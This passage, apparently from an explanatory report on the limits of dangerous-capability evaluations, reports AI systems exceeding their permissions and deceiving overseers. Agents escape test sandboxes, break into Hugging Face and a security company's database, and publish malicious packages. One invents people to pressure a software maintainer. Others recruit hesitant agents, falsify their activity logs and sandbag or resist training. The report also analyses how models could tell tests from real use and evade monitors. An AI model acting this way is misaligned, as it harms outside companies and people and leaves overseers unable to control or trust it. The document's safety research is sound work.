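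On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. These results are a strong reply to the worry that good demonstrations are too expensive to collect in large numbers. They are less reassuring about a model that holds back on only one task in a thousand, because fixing those rare cases would barely change its average score in training.

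Training on one kind of problem often unlocked others also, even when the researchers had given each kind its own password. But training on subjects that had never been locked didn't work well. An evaluator who trained a model only on tasks where it had no reason to hold back might learn little about its ability on other tasks.

Greenblatt and colleagues checked whether their method of hiding the abilities had made those abilities too easy to recover. In a toy problem, they compared models that had learned to hide an ability in a late round of training with models that had learned to hide it from the start. Unlocking the second group took two to four times as much data, which was still a small amount.

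Weak demonstrations recovered much less of the locked models' ability. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, which is mediocre at these tasks, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often fell well short of their true ability. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

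When people do a takeover task badly or can't do it at all, they can't demonstrate it well to a model, but they can still use reinforcement learning if they can grade the results. In the password experiments, rewarding correct answers often recovered most of the locked model's ability, as long as the model sometimes got an answer right. This worked much less well on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a very weak one. If people can neither demonstrate the task nor grade the results, they have no signal to train the model on.

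Both methods are difficult to apply to work that lasts for weeks. Shlegeris and Stastny suggest that a trusted model could demonstrate some of the smaller tasks within a long project, and that people could show how to divide it up. This could reveal that a model was hiding its skill at one stage of the project, but it would not reveal an ability that the model gains only by learning as it works.

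### When the model controls its own training data

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts, so it can influence what it learns. In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids good strategies during this training so that they are never rewarded. In Shlegeris and Stastny's example, a model knows of a Linux security flaw that nobody else has found and wants to save it for later. Developers reward the model for breaking into Linux machines, but it never uses the flaw, so they learn nothing about the flaw.

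The model in this example knows exactly what to avoid. A model that didn't know which approach would succeed might try it by accident, and training would then reinforce it. Shlegeris and Stastny are therefore most pessimistic about secrets the model already holds, and less worried about models deliberately failing to learn new skills.

Developers could respond in several ways. Clymer suggests that people could tell the model to try a particular strategy and check whether it did so competently. They could also train a second AI to propose strategies. Shlegeris and Stastny suggest mixing in demonstrations from other sources, or having several models explore at once, so that a good attempt by one becomes training data for the others. These methods help little if only the model being tested knows which strategy would work.

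Jang and colleagues built versions of Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, to resist reinforcement learning, and then tried to train the resistance away. On a coding benchmark, the original model passed about 65% of the tests. The altered version did equally well in ordinary use, but passed only about 20% when it saw signs of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning recovered much of the ability in versions that had been weakly trained to resist, but performance under evaluation stayed flat in those that had been strongly trained to do so.

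On biosecurity questions, the altered model had a search tool, and training rewarded it for correct answers. Its accuracy rose in ordinary use but fell when it classified the situation as an evaluation. A developer who looked only at the evaluation results would have thought that training was making the model worse.

Resistance was much weaker when Jang and colleagues merely instructed a model to underperform. On a task that involved writing fast code for graphics chips, an instructed model returned to normal performance within 100 training steps, while one trained to resist did so for more than 500. Models also resisted less successfully when a partly correct answer earned partial credit, because their attempts then differed in quality and training could strengthen the better ones. Evaluators therefore have good reason to reward each completed step of a cyber range instead of only the final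 takeover.

Training on demonstrations worked where reinforcement learning had failed. On the biosecurity questions, 10 steps of training on correct examples raised accuracy under evaluation from 80% to 98%. On the coding benchmark, even the most resistant model recovered after about 100 steps. The coding demonstrations came from a smaller Qwen model, with the poor answers filtered out, so the model producing them didn't have to be stronger than the one being trained.

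Jang and colleagues used only one reinforcement learning algorithm and one family of models, and stronger training might have overcome the resistance. Their experiment still shows that a flat training curve alone isn't enough to tell whether a model lacks an ability or is avoiding it. Wallace and colleagues' flat result for gpt-oss at hacking is easier to trust because they had separate evidence that the model was simply weak.

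#### Whether leading models do this

Jang and colleagues also looked for exploration hacking in unmodified leading models. They told the models that a high score would lead to shutdown or retraining, and varied how much else they explained. With a full explanation and a suggested strategy, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45. With little explanation, models mostly answered honestly, refused or withheld harmful information.

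In a second version, 12 models had to find the same information in files. An AI judge classified 23.3% of responses as exploration hacking when the files contained all of it, and 17.9% when they contained the least. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models don't do this spontaneously, because many reasoned about their training without acting on it. The 17.9% is consistent with that conclusion only if a model that has read about its training in a file doesn't count as acting spontaneously. Models may come across such files outside experiments, and some of the models tested now have more capable successors.

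### Trying to catch a model that is holding back

If evaluators could reliably spot sandbagging, they could discount the failures it caused and trust the rest. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether people could spot it in a game described by Taylor and colleagues. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to hide abilities. The other three were honest, but two of them had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead a second team. That team, of three or four people, had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

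The investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, then another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. To be counted as right, they had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger and 50% or less for an honest model.

| Model | Truth | Estimate before training | Estimate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
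| Cedar | held back on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | held back on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | honest | 95% | 95% |

They judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. At first they were confident that only Cedar should be deployed. Cedar was a large model that imitated the mistakes of a smaller one so well that its transcripts contained nothing suspicious. Yew, which they suspected most, was a copy of the small honest model they were using for comparison, padded to look bigger. They expected more from a model that appeared that large, so they mistook its ordinary failures for deceit.

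Taylor and colleagues think the investigators probably exaggerated their estimates because the rules rewarded confidence. But that would not explain why they trusted Cedar. One method, which used probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity), did indicate deception on many of Cedar's tasks during the first phase. The investigators didn't trust the probes because double negatives also set them off.

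Training was much better at removing the sandbagging than at identifying it. Training on a single correct demonstration of each task fully restored the performance of both sandbagging models. Oak's hacking score rose by about 35 points, although the password had raised it by only 13, so the training probably did more than undo the sandbagging. Honest models sometimes improved too, including Baobab, which remained under suspicion because it gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions.

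An evaluator can find out what a model can do without knowing why it did badly before, as long as training brings out the ability. For this reason, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the actual test tasks.

Training on one task did not always improve performance on others. After one science demonstration, Cedar improved by 17 points at hacking and 41 at noughts and crosses. Oak, which held back only on hacking, barely improved at it after training on other tasks. So ten expensive attempts may not fix a thousand other abilities, at least in a selective model. The investigators didn't have time to train on hacking tasks during the game, so they wrongly cleared Oak. Outside testers with only a few days could easily make the same mistake.

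A correct demonstration of a takeover task is also much harder to get than the answer to a science question. Before any model had solved Zero Energy, evaluators would have needed a person to solve it and record each step. Taylor and colleagues add that one model's demonstrations may disrupt another model's reasoning, and that perhaps nobody can write a good demonstration for open-ended work.

Developers do look for sandbagging. In its dangerous-capability tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 transcripts for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort, and people then reviewed the 20 that scored above a low threshold. All 20 came from AI research tasks. Such a review should catch a model like Claude 3.7, which wrote its plan down, but Cedar would probably have passed it.

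### What purpose-built sandbaggers can show

Researchers study models they have built to underperform unless given a password. They can use the password to measure a model's true ability, then see how much of that ability a method recovers without it. If the method fails, that is a clear reason to doubt it. Success is harder to interpret, because a model that developed the habit of underperforming on its own might work differently.

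Greenblatt and colleagues give reasons why their results may be optimistic. Their models followed a simple rule for when to hide an ability, while a real model's reasons could depend on its situation in complicated ways. The researchers had also trained the hidden skills directly, which may have made them easier to elicit. Taylor and colleagues agree that abilities might be harder to elicit from real sandbaggers, because such models could adapt to each attempt.

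The bias could make detection look either harder or easier than it is. Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model without planning. A model that had to work out when to hold back might reveal this in its written reasoning. The models that Jang and colleagues built did reason in this way, and simple AI monitors caught them. On the coding benchmark, monitors that saw only the final code and a short justification also caught them, so these models' mistakes must have been less convincing than Cedar's.

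Clymer argues that a good theory reduces the need for perfect imitations. If training removes sandbagging because sandbagging is a simple habit that lowers the score, training should work however the habit arose. The experiments with demonstrations fit that prediction across several kinds of model, though they all concern abilities that someone could demonstrate. Clymer also notes that a capable enough model might sandbag on the tests of sandbagging. To rule that out, evaluators would need to test whether it can, and it might sandbag on that test too.

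### Whether a model can tell a test from the real world

A model that shows its abilities only when it expects to benefit might reveal them in a test it mistook for a real opportunity, so evaluators would have to make the test convincing. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) collects evidence that models often recognise tests. For example, while searching a long text for a fact, Claude 3 Opus remarked that the sentence it found was so out of place that someone was probably testing it.

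A model's ability to recognise real use also matters, and *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* distinguishes this from the ability to recognise tests. A cautious model could treat every doubtful situation as a test and wait until it was sure it was in real use. *Deployment Awareness*, an earlier version of the argument, gives the example of a model that is sure only 1% of the time, which would still have about 100 chances to act in 10,000 real jobs.

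A 2026 post by Vojta and a co-author, Tomáš, explains how a model could become sure whether it is being tested without finding proof. The model could ask how much its situation would have cost to stage, and whether any evaluator would have paid that much. For example, a message from someone who claims to control a nuclear arsenal and asks whether to use it to make the AI ruler of the world takes a minute to type. A familiar benchmark might cost a few hundred dollars to run. An evaluator could easily afford either one, so the model should assume that both are tests.

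An AI helping a leading laboratory build its next model would see years of consistent research notes, messages and experimental results, and it could run experiments of its own. Faking all that in a test would take an enormous amount of work, especially for an outsider. Every detail would have to be consistent with every other, because the model would need to find only a few contradictions to recognise the fake. Fifty facts make 1,225 pairs that could conflict, and 500 facts make almost 125,000.

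The argument assumes a model that is capable, misaligned and strategic, and that knows roughly how developers test it. Vojta and Tomáš don't claim that such a model is likely. They conjecture that the most important uses of AI will also be the most expensive to imitate, because important work needs a lot of real information. They haven't proved this, and nobody has measured how the cost of a convincing test grows with task difficulty.

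Toy environments are among the cheapest to build. A capable model could hardly mistake even Zero Energy for a real company. If such a model were hiding its hacking ability, making the range a little more realistic wouldn't reveal it. Training the model on demonstrations would be more promising, because that doesn't depend on deceiving the model.

#### Countermeasures

Vojta and Tomáš consider several ways to make tests and real use harder for a model to tell apart. Developers could limit what the model sees, but this would only work if they did so in both settings. For example, if a model never has internet access in tests, internet access becomes a sign of real use. Vojta and Tomáš doubt that a model could do demanding jobs without the information that reveals which setting it is in.

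They advise against adding deliberate errors to real use so that errors no longer point to a test. Developers could copy only the test flaws they had noticed, and couldn't put errors into information that the job depends on. They think it is more promising to tell the model not to examine its surroundings more than the task requires, and to report when it becomes sure whether it is in a test or in real use. Developers could then treat disobedience as a warning sign. However, some jobs would reveal this even to an obedient model.

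They prefer to test models on work that the tester really does. A laboratory that already uses AI in its research can easily reuse real data and tasks. The test still has to prevent real consequences, and a model might notice signs of this, such as a grant application whose deadline has already passed.

Even if a model couldn't tell tests from real use, some risk would remain if it acted only occasionally. Suppose developers run N tests for each real use, and the model acts on an apparent opportunity to take over with the same small probability each time. The odds that it first acts in a test are then about N to 1. With nine tests for each real use, there is still a 10% chance that it first acts in the real world. Lowering that chance to 0.1% would take 999 tests for each real use.

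*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) reaches a more hopeful result in a mathematical model. A developer who can hide from an AI whether a task is real can either expose a misaligned AI during testing or discourage it from misbehaving afterwards, and more tests help. The result assumes that the developer can hide this, which Vojta and Tomáš think will be too expensive when the stakes are highest.

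A commenter on the 2026 post objected that a model can't be sure what a test costs to make. It might be running in 2032, when fakes are cheap, while believing it is 2026. The testers might also invent its surroundings as it goes along and rewind whenever it notices a mistake. Vojta replied that in a complicated scene the testers would have to rewind constantly, often without knowing what had made the model suspicious. As for tests from the future, a model that acted on a real opportunity in 2028 might take over before anyone could run the 2032 test.

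## Options a model has outside the test

Even if a model tries its hardest in a test and evaluators bring out everything it can do there, it may be able to do more once the test is over. Its effective options are the courses of action it could carry out with the skills, access, time and help it actually has, so they can grow even if its skills stay the same. For example, a woman who knows how to drive can't drive to work while her neighbour has the car, but she can once the neighbour brings it back.

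In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (September 2025), Carlsmith writes that an AI's options depend on its capabilities and its environment. He divides the environment into the local environment, where the developer means to train or use the AI, and the broader environment, which is the rest of the world. Some parts of an environment are there to detect bad behaviour and respond to it, as prison guards do, while others only make it harder, as prison bars do.

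Carlsmith was asking how to restrict an AI's options, but his division also helps interpret a failed test. Evaluators test the model's own capabilities in surroundings they have built, so the result applies to the model in those surroundings. Carlsmith hopes people can use AIs that are capable enough to help greatly but unable to disempower humanity given our countermeasures. An AI could become able to disempower humanity without changing itself if, for example, the company running it cut monitoring to save money.

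He thinks the main difficulty is strategies that people could not have come up with in advance, or could not recognise as dangerous while an AI was carrying them out. The test won't include strategies nobody thought of, and the fallback plan of watching for surprises after release won't catch strategies nobody recognises as dangerous. The unplanned routes that models found in 2026 were mostly more ordinary. People could have thought of them, and some OpenAI staff had already seen early signs of them, but the tests did not allow for them.

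### Routes the designers did not plan

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that models had left the planned exercise during a cyber test and acted against real people or systems.

The largest case began with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and recover a hidden string. OpenAI ran its agents on isolated virtual machines, with weaker safeguards than its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around the isolation through a shared internal service, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of this.

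Agents that were stuck on an exercise about one program got administrator access to a real company's servers. Their benchmark scores did not indicate that they could do this. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents who looked for a way to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake. Since every model fails an impossible task, that failure is not evidence that a model lacks ability.

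An evaluator could not have predicted the break-in by considering what would raise the agents' scores. The agents had already found a general way to work out the hidden strings. They believed that OpenAI's scoring software would also check how they had obtained the strings, and Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that check worked. The software made no such check, so the attack could not have gained them anything.

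Anthropic (2026) describes seven runs, grouped into four incidents, in which a configuration mistake left Claude models connected to the internet from a partner's test environment. The evaluators had told the models they had no internet access and had not limited where the models could search for the hidden string. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target.

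Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. It needed an email address to do this, and a phone number to register the address. It looked for money to pay for a number but failed to get any, then found a free email service that worked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. An evaluator who had tested whether Mythos 5 could obtain a phone number might have recorded a failure and wrongly concluded that it could not publish the package.

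AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. The evaluators had given the models internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. The exercise was built to test attacks on computers, but in the worst case Mythos 5 also tried to persuade a person. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

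In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules. The prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went outside the exercise in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

In all three cases, the model had options that the planned task did not include. Some tests leave routes out by design, and an evaluator can at least list those. But OpenAI and Anthropic had believed that their models could not reach the internet, so even a careful list of possible strategies would have been based on a false description of the test.

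None of this shows that the agents could take over. They were trying to complete exercises and did not try to gain lasting power over people, and operators could still shut them down. AISI stopped its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of its alert. OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights. The models also ran without some of the protections that public models have. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked three of the four incidents it has studied in depth. But AISI describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several of its cases, because it depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

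Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, judged its reasons invalid. When they replayed the situation in simulation, the model frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. What the model believed matters a great deal for judging its motives but much less for judging its ability, because the database it entered in Anthropic's test was real either way.

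#### How far the Hugging Face attack was from a takeover

Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover that begins with the AI company itself. She is measuring from the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, when single agents edited test files or looked up answers.

In Cotra's account, the agents would still have to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside the company, then disable the systems meant to find it, draw newer models into it, and wait while the company handed more and more of its work to AI. By then governments and armed forces might depend on the same AI systems. Cotra thinks leading agents will probably be capable of the hidden operation within six months. One commenter listed possible means of takeover, from a biological weapon to a robot coup, and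 doubted that most of them would exist so soon. Another took her to mean only that the hidden operation could come that quickly, which fits the explanation she later added to the post.

Her 50% is an impression, and nobody has a scale for measuring the distance. It also rests on how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their aims were and how much they deceived, which she calls dimensions of propensity. The attack is harder to interpret as evidence of what the agents could have done if they had wanted power. They were hardly trying to hide from people, so the fact that they were discovered is little evidence of how well they could have hidden. The later steps in her account also depend at least as much on what people do, such as supplying the computers and handing over the work, as on the agents' skill.

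#### When the unplanned route is inside the test

Models find unplanned routes inside tests too, and evaluators call this cheating. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task a model completes half the time, counted in hours of a skilled person's work. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

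| How METR treats the cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for a developer who wants to know whether the model can do honest work. But the resulting 11.3 hours is too low to trust as a limit on what the model could do in the world, since a model seeking power would have no reason to follow the task's rules. The 270 hours obtained by counting cheating as success may be far too high, because a trick that works on METR's scoring software may not work on anything else. METR instead used other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its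 rivals.

### Many attempts instead of one

Some unplanned routes appear very rarely. When Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs, it found six in which a model had attacked real systems, or about one in 23,500. An evaluator who had looked at only 100 of those runs would almost certainly have missed all six. The runs covered many different exercises, so this rate isn't the success rate of any one strategy.

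A model in wide use could make far more attempts than its evaluators ever watched. Suppose again that a model fails all 100 runs of a test, which leaves an upper bound of about 3% on each attempt, with 95% confidence. The true figure may be zero. If it is 3%, however, and the model makes 100 independent attempts in the real world, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95%

A model that has failed 100 times could be one that will never succeed or one that will almost certainly succeed if it keeps trying.

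For a model to have less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, its chance per attempt must be below about 0.01%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 test runs without a success, or roughly 300 for each attempt the model might make in the real world. If each run cost $168, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's solves of Zero Energy, the total would be about $5 million. A large developer could afford that for a single exercise, but not easily for every route on a long list.

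#### What happens after a failure

In the real world, a failed attempt may alert somebody. Suppose each failure has a 50% chance of being caught, and getting caught ends the effort. Each attempt then has a 3% chance of succeeding, a 48.5% chance of failing and being caught, and a 48.5% chance of failing unnoticed, after which the model tries again. Only the first two outcomes end the effort, so the chance that the model eventually succeeds is 3 in 51.5, or about 6%.

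In general, with a success rate p and a chance c that a failure ends the effort, the chance of eventual success over unlimited attempts is

p / (p + c(1 − p))

With at most 100 attempts at 3%, the results are:

| Chance that a failure ends the effort | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 100% | 3% |

The model's skill is the same in every row. Good detection brings its chance of success close to the figure for a single attempt, while weak detection leaves it near the figure for 100 attempts. An evaluator who wants to use a failed test to judge what the model could do in the real world therefore needs an estimate of c, which can't be obtained from a test range without defenders.

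The summer's incidents give some idea of how detection works in practice. At AISI, the unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July and triggered an alert on 28 July. At OpenAI it took much longer. In late May, a team there saw agents leaving each other messages. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents entered Hugging Face's servers two weeks later. Detection doesn't count towards c if the effort continues afterwards, as it did at OpenAI.

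OpenAI did not run its usual monitors of the models' written reasoning during these evaluations. It estimates that the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is a reason to expect a higher c for models that OpenAI now monitors, provided that someone acts on the alert.

Carlsmith describes two ways even a reliable check can fail. Defenders may lack the resources to apply it to every action. If reviewers examine a random one in 1,000 actions and a plan needs only five bad actions, there is a 99.5% chance that they examine none of the five. A plan with 1,000 bad actions would escape review only about 37% of the time. The check may also be too slow. If defenders take an hour to respond and the model can make 20 attempts in that hour, each with a 3% chance of success, it has about a 46% chance of succeeding before anyone stops it, even if they notice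 its first failure.

Using many copies at once makes the model more likely to be caught. If 700 copies take part and each has an independent 1% chance of attracting attention, the chance that somebody notices at least one is about 99.9%. A developer that recognises the problem can then shut down all the copies together, but this is no help if they have already finished.

#### Attempts that are not independent

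The 95% figure assumes that attempts are independent. But copies of a model share the same weights, so they tend to share the same weaknesses. Suppose a model can always break into 3% of company networks and never into the rest. Its chance of breaking into a randomly chosen network is 3%, even if it tries 100 times, because whatever stops it the first time stops it every time. If it attacks 100 different networks, its chance of breaking into at least one is 95%. An evaluator who runs a single test range 100 times therefore learns very little about how the model would do against other networks.

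Failures can also make later attempts more likely to succeed. If a lock has 100 possible codes, 100 copies of a model that each guess once at random, without communicating, have about a 63% chance of opening it. If they share a list of the codes they have tried and avoid repeating them, they are certain to open it, even though no copy is more capable than before.

OpenAI's agents shared information in this way. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, and some risked ruining their own runs with experiments to get information for the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run these experiments. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several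 milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run.

Scores from such a test are hard to interpret, whether the agents succeed or fail. A success might be the work of the group rather than the agent that submitted it. If the isolation holds and every agent fails, the evaluators have learned what single agents can do, but a thousand agents working together might do more. Evaluators also can't estimate the group's ability by multiplying one agent's work by 1,200, because the agents got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests to pause.

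A model that can leave notes for its successors also has more time than any single test run suggests. Anthropic's seven runs each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. A test run ends when its budget runs out, and the agent's knowledge of the problem is normally lost. Cotra notes that the projects on OpenAI's message board continued after the agents that started them were gone, because new agents read the old messages and carried on the work.

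### Changes after the test

Developers and customers deliberately change a model and its resources after the test, because better tools and further training make it more useful. The assumption that both stay the same therefore fails. A firm may connect a model to its email and payment system in the week after release. Better ways of drawing out a model's abilities can produce large gains, so a scaffold published months later could have as much effect as a new model.

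Clymer's essay for Redwood Research explains that a test team can't fully stand in for attackers if anyone can download the model. Attackers could later use better ways of training it or building software around it, and no team can match what the whole field of machine learning will publish.

A model's work can also give it resources it lacked at the start. OpenAI's agents built shared tools, wrote up what they had learned about the company's systems, and passed on ways of reaching the internet. When OpenAI rebuilt the service they were using, it wiped their message board, but within days agents in a new round of tests had built another. Later agents could use everything the earlier ones had left. Evaluators who want to know what a model can do after a month inside a company should therefore test it with the notes, files and logins it would have by then. Without them, a fresh copy may fail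 at tasks that the established one could do easily.

#### Access that people grant

People sometimes use a model's test results to decide how much access to give it. A low score on a hacking test may persuade a company that the model can safely work on its internal software. The model then has passwords, knowledge of the network and the trust of its colleagues, none of which it had in the test. With these, it might not need to break in, so the low score would matter much less.

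AISI gave agents open internet access because it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. It says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It now requires evaluators to justify internet access for each test.

More access usually comes with more supervision, which can remove options. After the incidents, Anthropic introduced live monitors, which reliably caught the behaviour when it tested them on those incidents. But a monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's argument that everything was simulated persuaded the monitor too. Evaluators who rely on a monitor to limit a model's options therefore need to test whether the model's reasoning can mislead it.

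#### Money and human help

A model with money has more options because it can pay people to do things it can't, such as passing an identity check. Mythos 5 failed to find money in Anthropic's test, but many businesses would routinely give an agent a budget. A test in which the model starts with nothing may be fair for a stolen copy on an unfamiliar machine, but it is too hard for an agent that already buys advertising for its employer.

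Human help matters even more, and evaluators have very little evidence about it. In AISI's test, the maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. These results are encouraging, but they come from only two people. After a single refusal, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that a randomly chosen maintainer would give in is 95%. Lowering that bound to about 3% would take 100 refusals, which would require deceiving 100 real people or finding volunteers who behave as if they didn't know about the test.

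The model also had to trick the maintainer, but other people might help knowingly, for money or because they want the AI to succeed. They could open a bank account, sign a lease or plug in a machine. If one user in a million would help and 50 million people use the model, it has 50 potential accomplices, although it would have to find them without first approaching someone who reports it. A test that gives the model no accomplice can't show what it could do with one, but evaluators can supply a stand-in, such as a member of staff who follows any instruction the model gives. Failure even with that help would be much stronger evidence that the model couldn't take over in the real world.

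#### Help from other AI systems

Other AI systems may be easier to recruit than people. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 OpenAI agents active on the message board while the attack on Hugging Face was accelerating, and more than 90% quickly joined in. Some hesitated over whether the attack was allowed, and a few refused and left. In a case OpenAI describes, one hesitant agent dropped its doubts when another posted a message telling it to go ahead, as if that other agent had the authority to give permission.

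Nearly all of these agents ran on two OpenAI models and had similar tasks, which may explain why they cooperated so readily. AISI found that one Mythos 5 agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up. AISI also found that an agent planted instructions where it expected unrelated AI coding tools to read and follow them. AISI judged that its most serious cases had failed, so they show that the model thought of getting help from other AI systems, but not that this works. A model tested alone in an otherwise empty network would have had no other AI systems to ask for help.

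The AI systems that developers use for supervision might be the most useful helpers in a takeover. Carlsmith warns that AIs that check other AIs' work might approve bad actions, and that AIs that look for security holes might leave some open. He suggests planting bad outputs to see whether the supervising AI reports them. This tests the model's surroundings, and an evaluator needs the result before assuming that supervision will work.

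### Testing again

A deployed model's situation keeps changing, so developers can treat each test result as valid for a limited time. Redwood Research recommends testing the model under conditions somewhat more favourable to it than its present ones, then repeating the test as tools, training methods and uses change. Evaluators then need to anticipate only the changes that might come before the next test, such as scaffolds that might appear in the next few months.

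How soon a developer needs to retest a model depends on how far the model scored below the level that the developer considers dangerous. Suppose it scored 10 points below, and better tools are adding about 2 points a month. The model would reach that level in five months. If a thorough test takes a month, and adding protections or withdrawing the model takes another, the developer has to start the next test within three months. If the gains doubled to 4 points a month, the model would reach the level in two and a half months, and the next test would have to begin after about two weeks. Gains don't arrive evenly, however, and one new tool could bring the model to that level in a day, so developers also need to retest whenever something important changes, including what the model has access to.

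Repeating a test is not enough if it missed a route. After its incidents, Anthropic added an exercise with a faulty setup and no permitted solution, a combination it had never tried. It also built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. This difference reflects what the models tend to do and doesn't show that the newer ones are less able. Anthropic expects its tests to have other gaps.

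Testers who see a model only from outside also can't see some changes in it. METR worries that, as training continues, models may become better at evading the developer's monitoring instead of behaving better. It says evaluators can't check this with an ordinary pre-release test because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Retesting protects people only if the developer can act on a bad result. While the model runs on the developer's secure servers, the developer can limit its tools, watch it more closely or switch it off. Once the weights are public, anyone who downloaded them in March can combine them with a scaffold published in November. The developer can retest the model then and find that it has become dangerous, but can't recall the copies. The same is true if someone steals the weights or the model copies itself to a machine the developer doesn't control.

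A developer could also lose control of a model even if the weights never left the company's computers. In the scenario Cotra describes, agents run a hidden operation on those computers and tamper with the systems meant to detect it. The company would still appear to hold the model securely, and might keep retesting a copy that behaved well while other copies continued the operation elsewhere in its network. OpenAI's agents did not get that far, but by 13 July they had worked out how to make some of their activity logs show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale examples of this in about 7% of the transcripts they checked.

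## What evaluators conclude when models stop failing

An inability argument works only if the model fails the test. In early 2025 Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, predicted that such arguments would stop working within a year.

This forecast was nearly right about the tests. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counted 19 tasks in METR's software suite that would take a person more than eight hours. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. A month later, a model finished The Last Ones for the first time. Developers had fewer and fewer tests that their models still clearly failed.

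It was premature as a forecast about takeover. In the same months, METR examined the best models inside four leading companies and concluded that the models still could not keep an operation going against a developer determined to stop it. By then, though, developers could no longer argue that a model was safe simply because it failed a dangerous task. Evaluators now make narrower claims about how far a model could get, and base them on much more than test scores.

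Without a clear failure, the burden of proof also shifts. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, though it had not shown that Astra had them. A developer that can't rule out such capabilities can't make an inability argument and needs a different argument for release.

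Clymer and colleagues describe three alternatives. A developer can argue that its safeguards would contain the model, that the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. Shlegeris works mainly on containment, which researchers call AI control, and which aims to build safeguards that would hold even if the model were trying to defeat them. A developer who relies on control is still claiming that the model is unable to do harm, though only with the safeguards in place. That claim probably can't hold for systems far more capable than people.

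### How far a rogue deployment could get

A rogue deployment is a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. An agent that secretly started copies of itself on its developer's servers would have created one. It would be much closer to a takeover if the developer could not find the copies or shut them down.

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could do this. It presented the results in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw reasoning it writes before acting. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

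METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Its conclusions, stated more plainly in its *Progress Report* (2026), depend on what the agents would have to achieve.

| What the agents would have to do | METR's conclusion for early 2026 |
|---|---|
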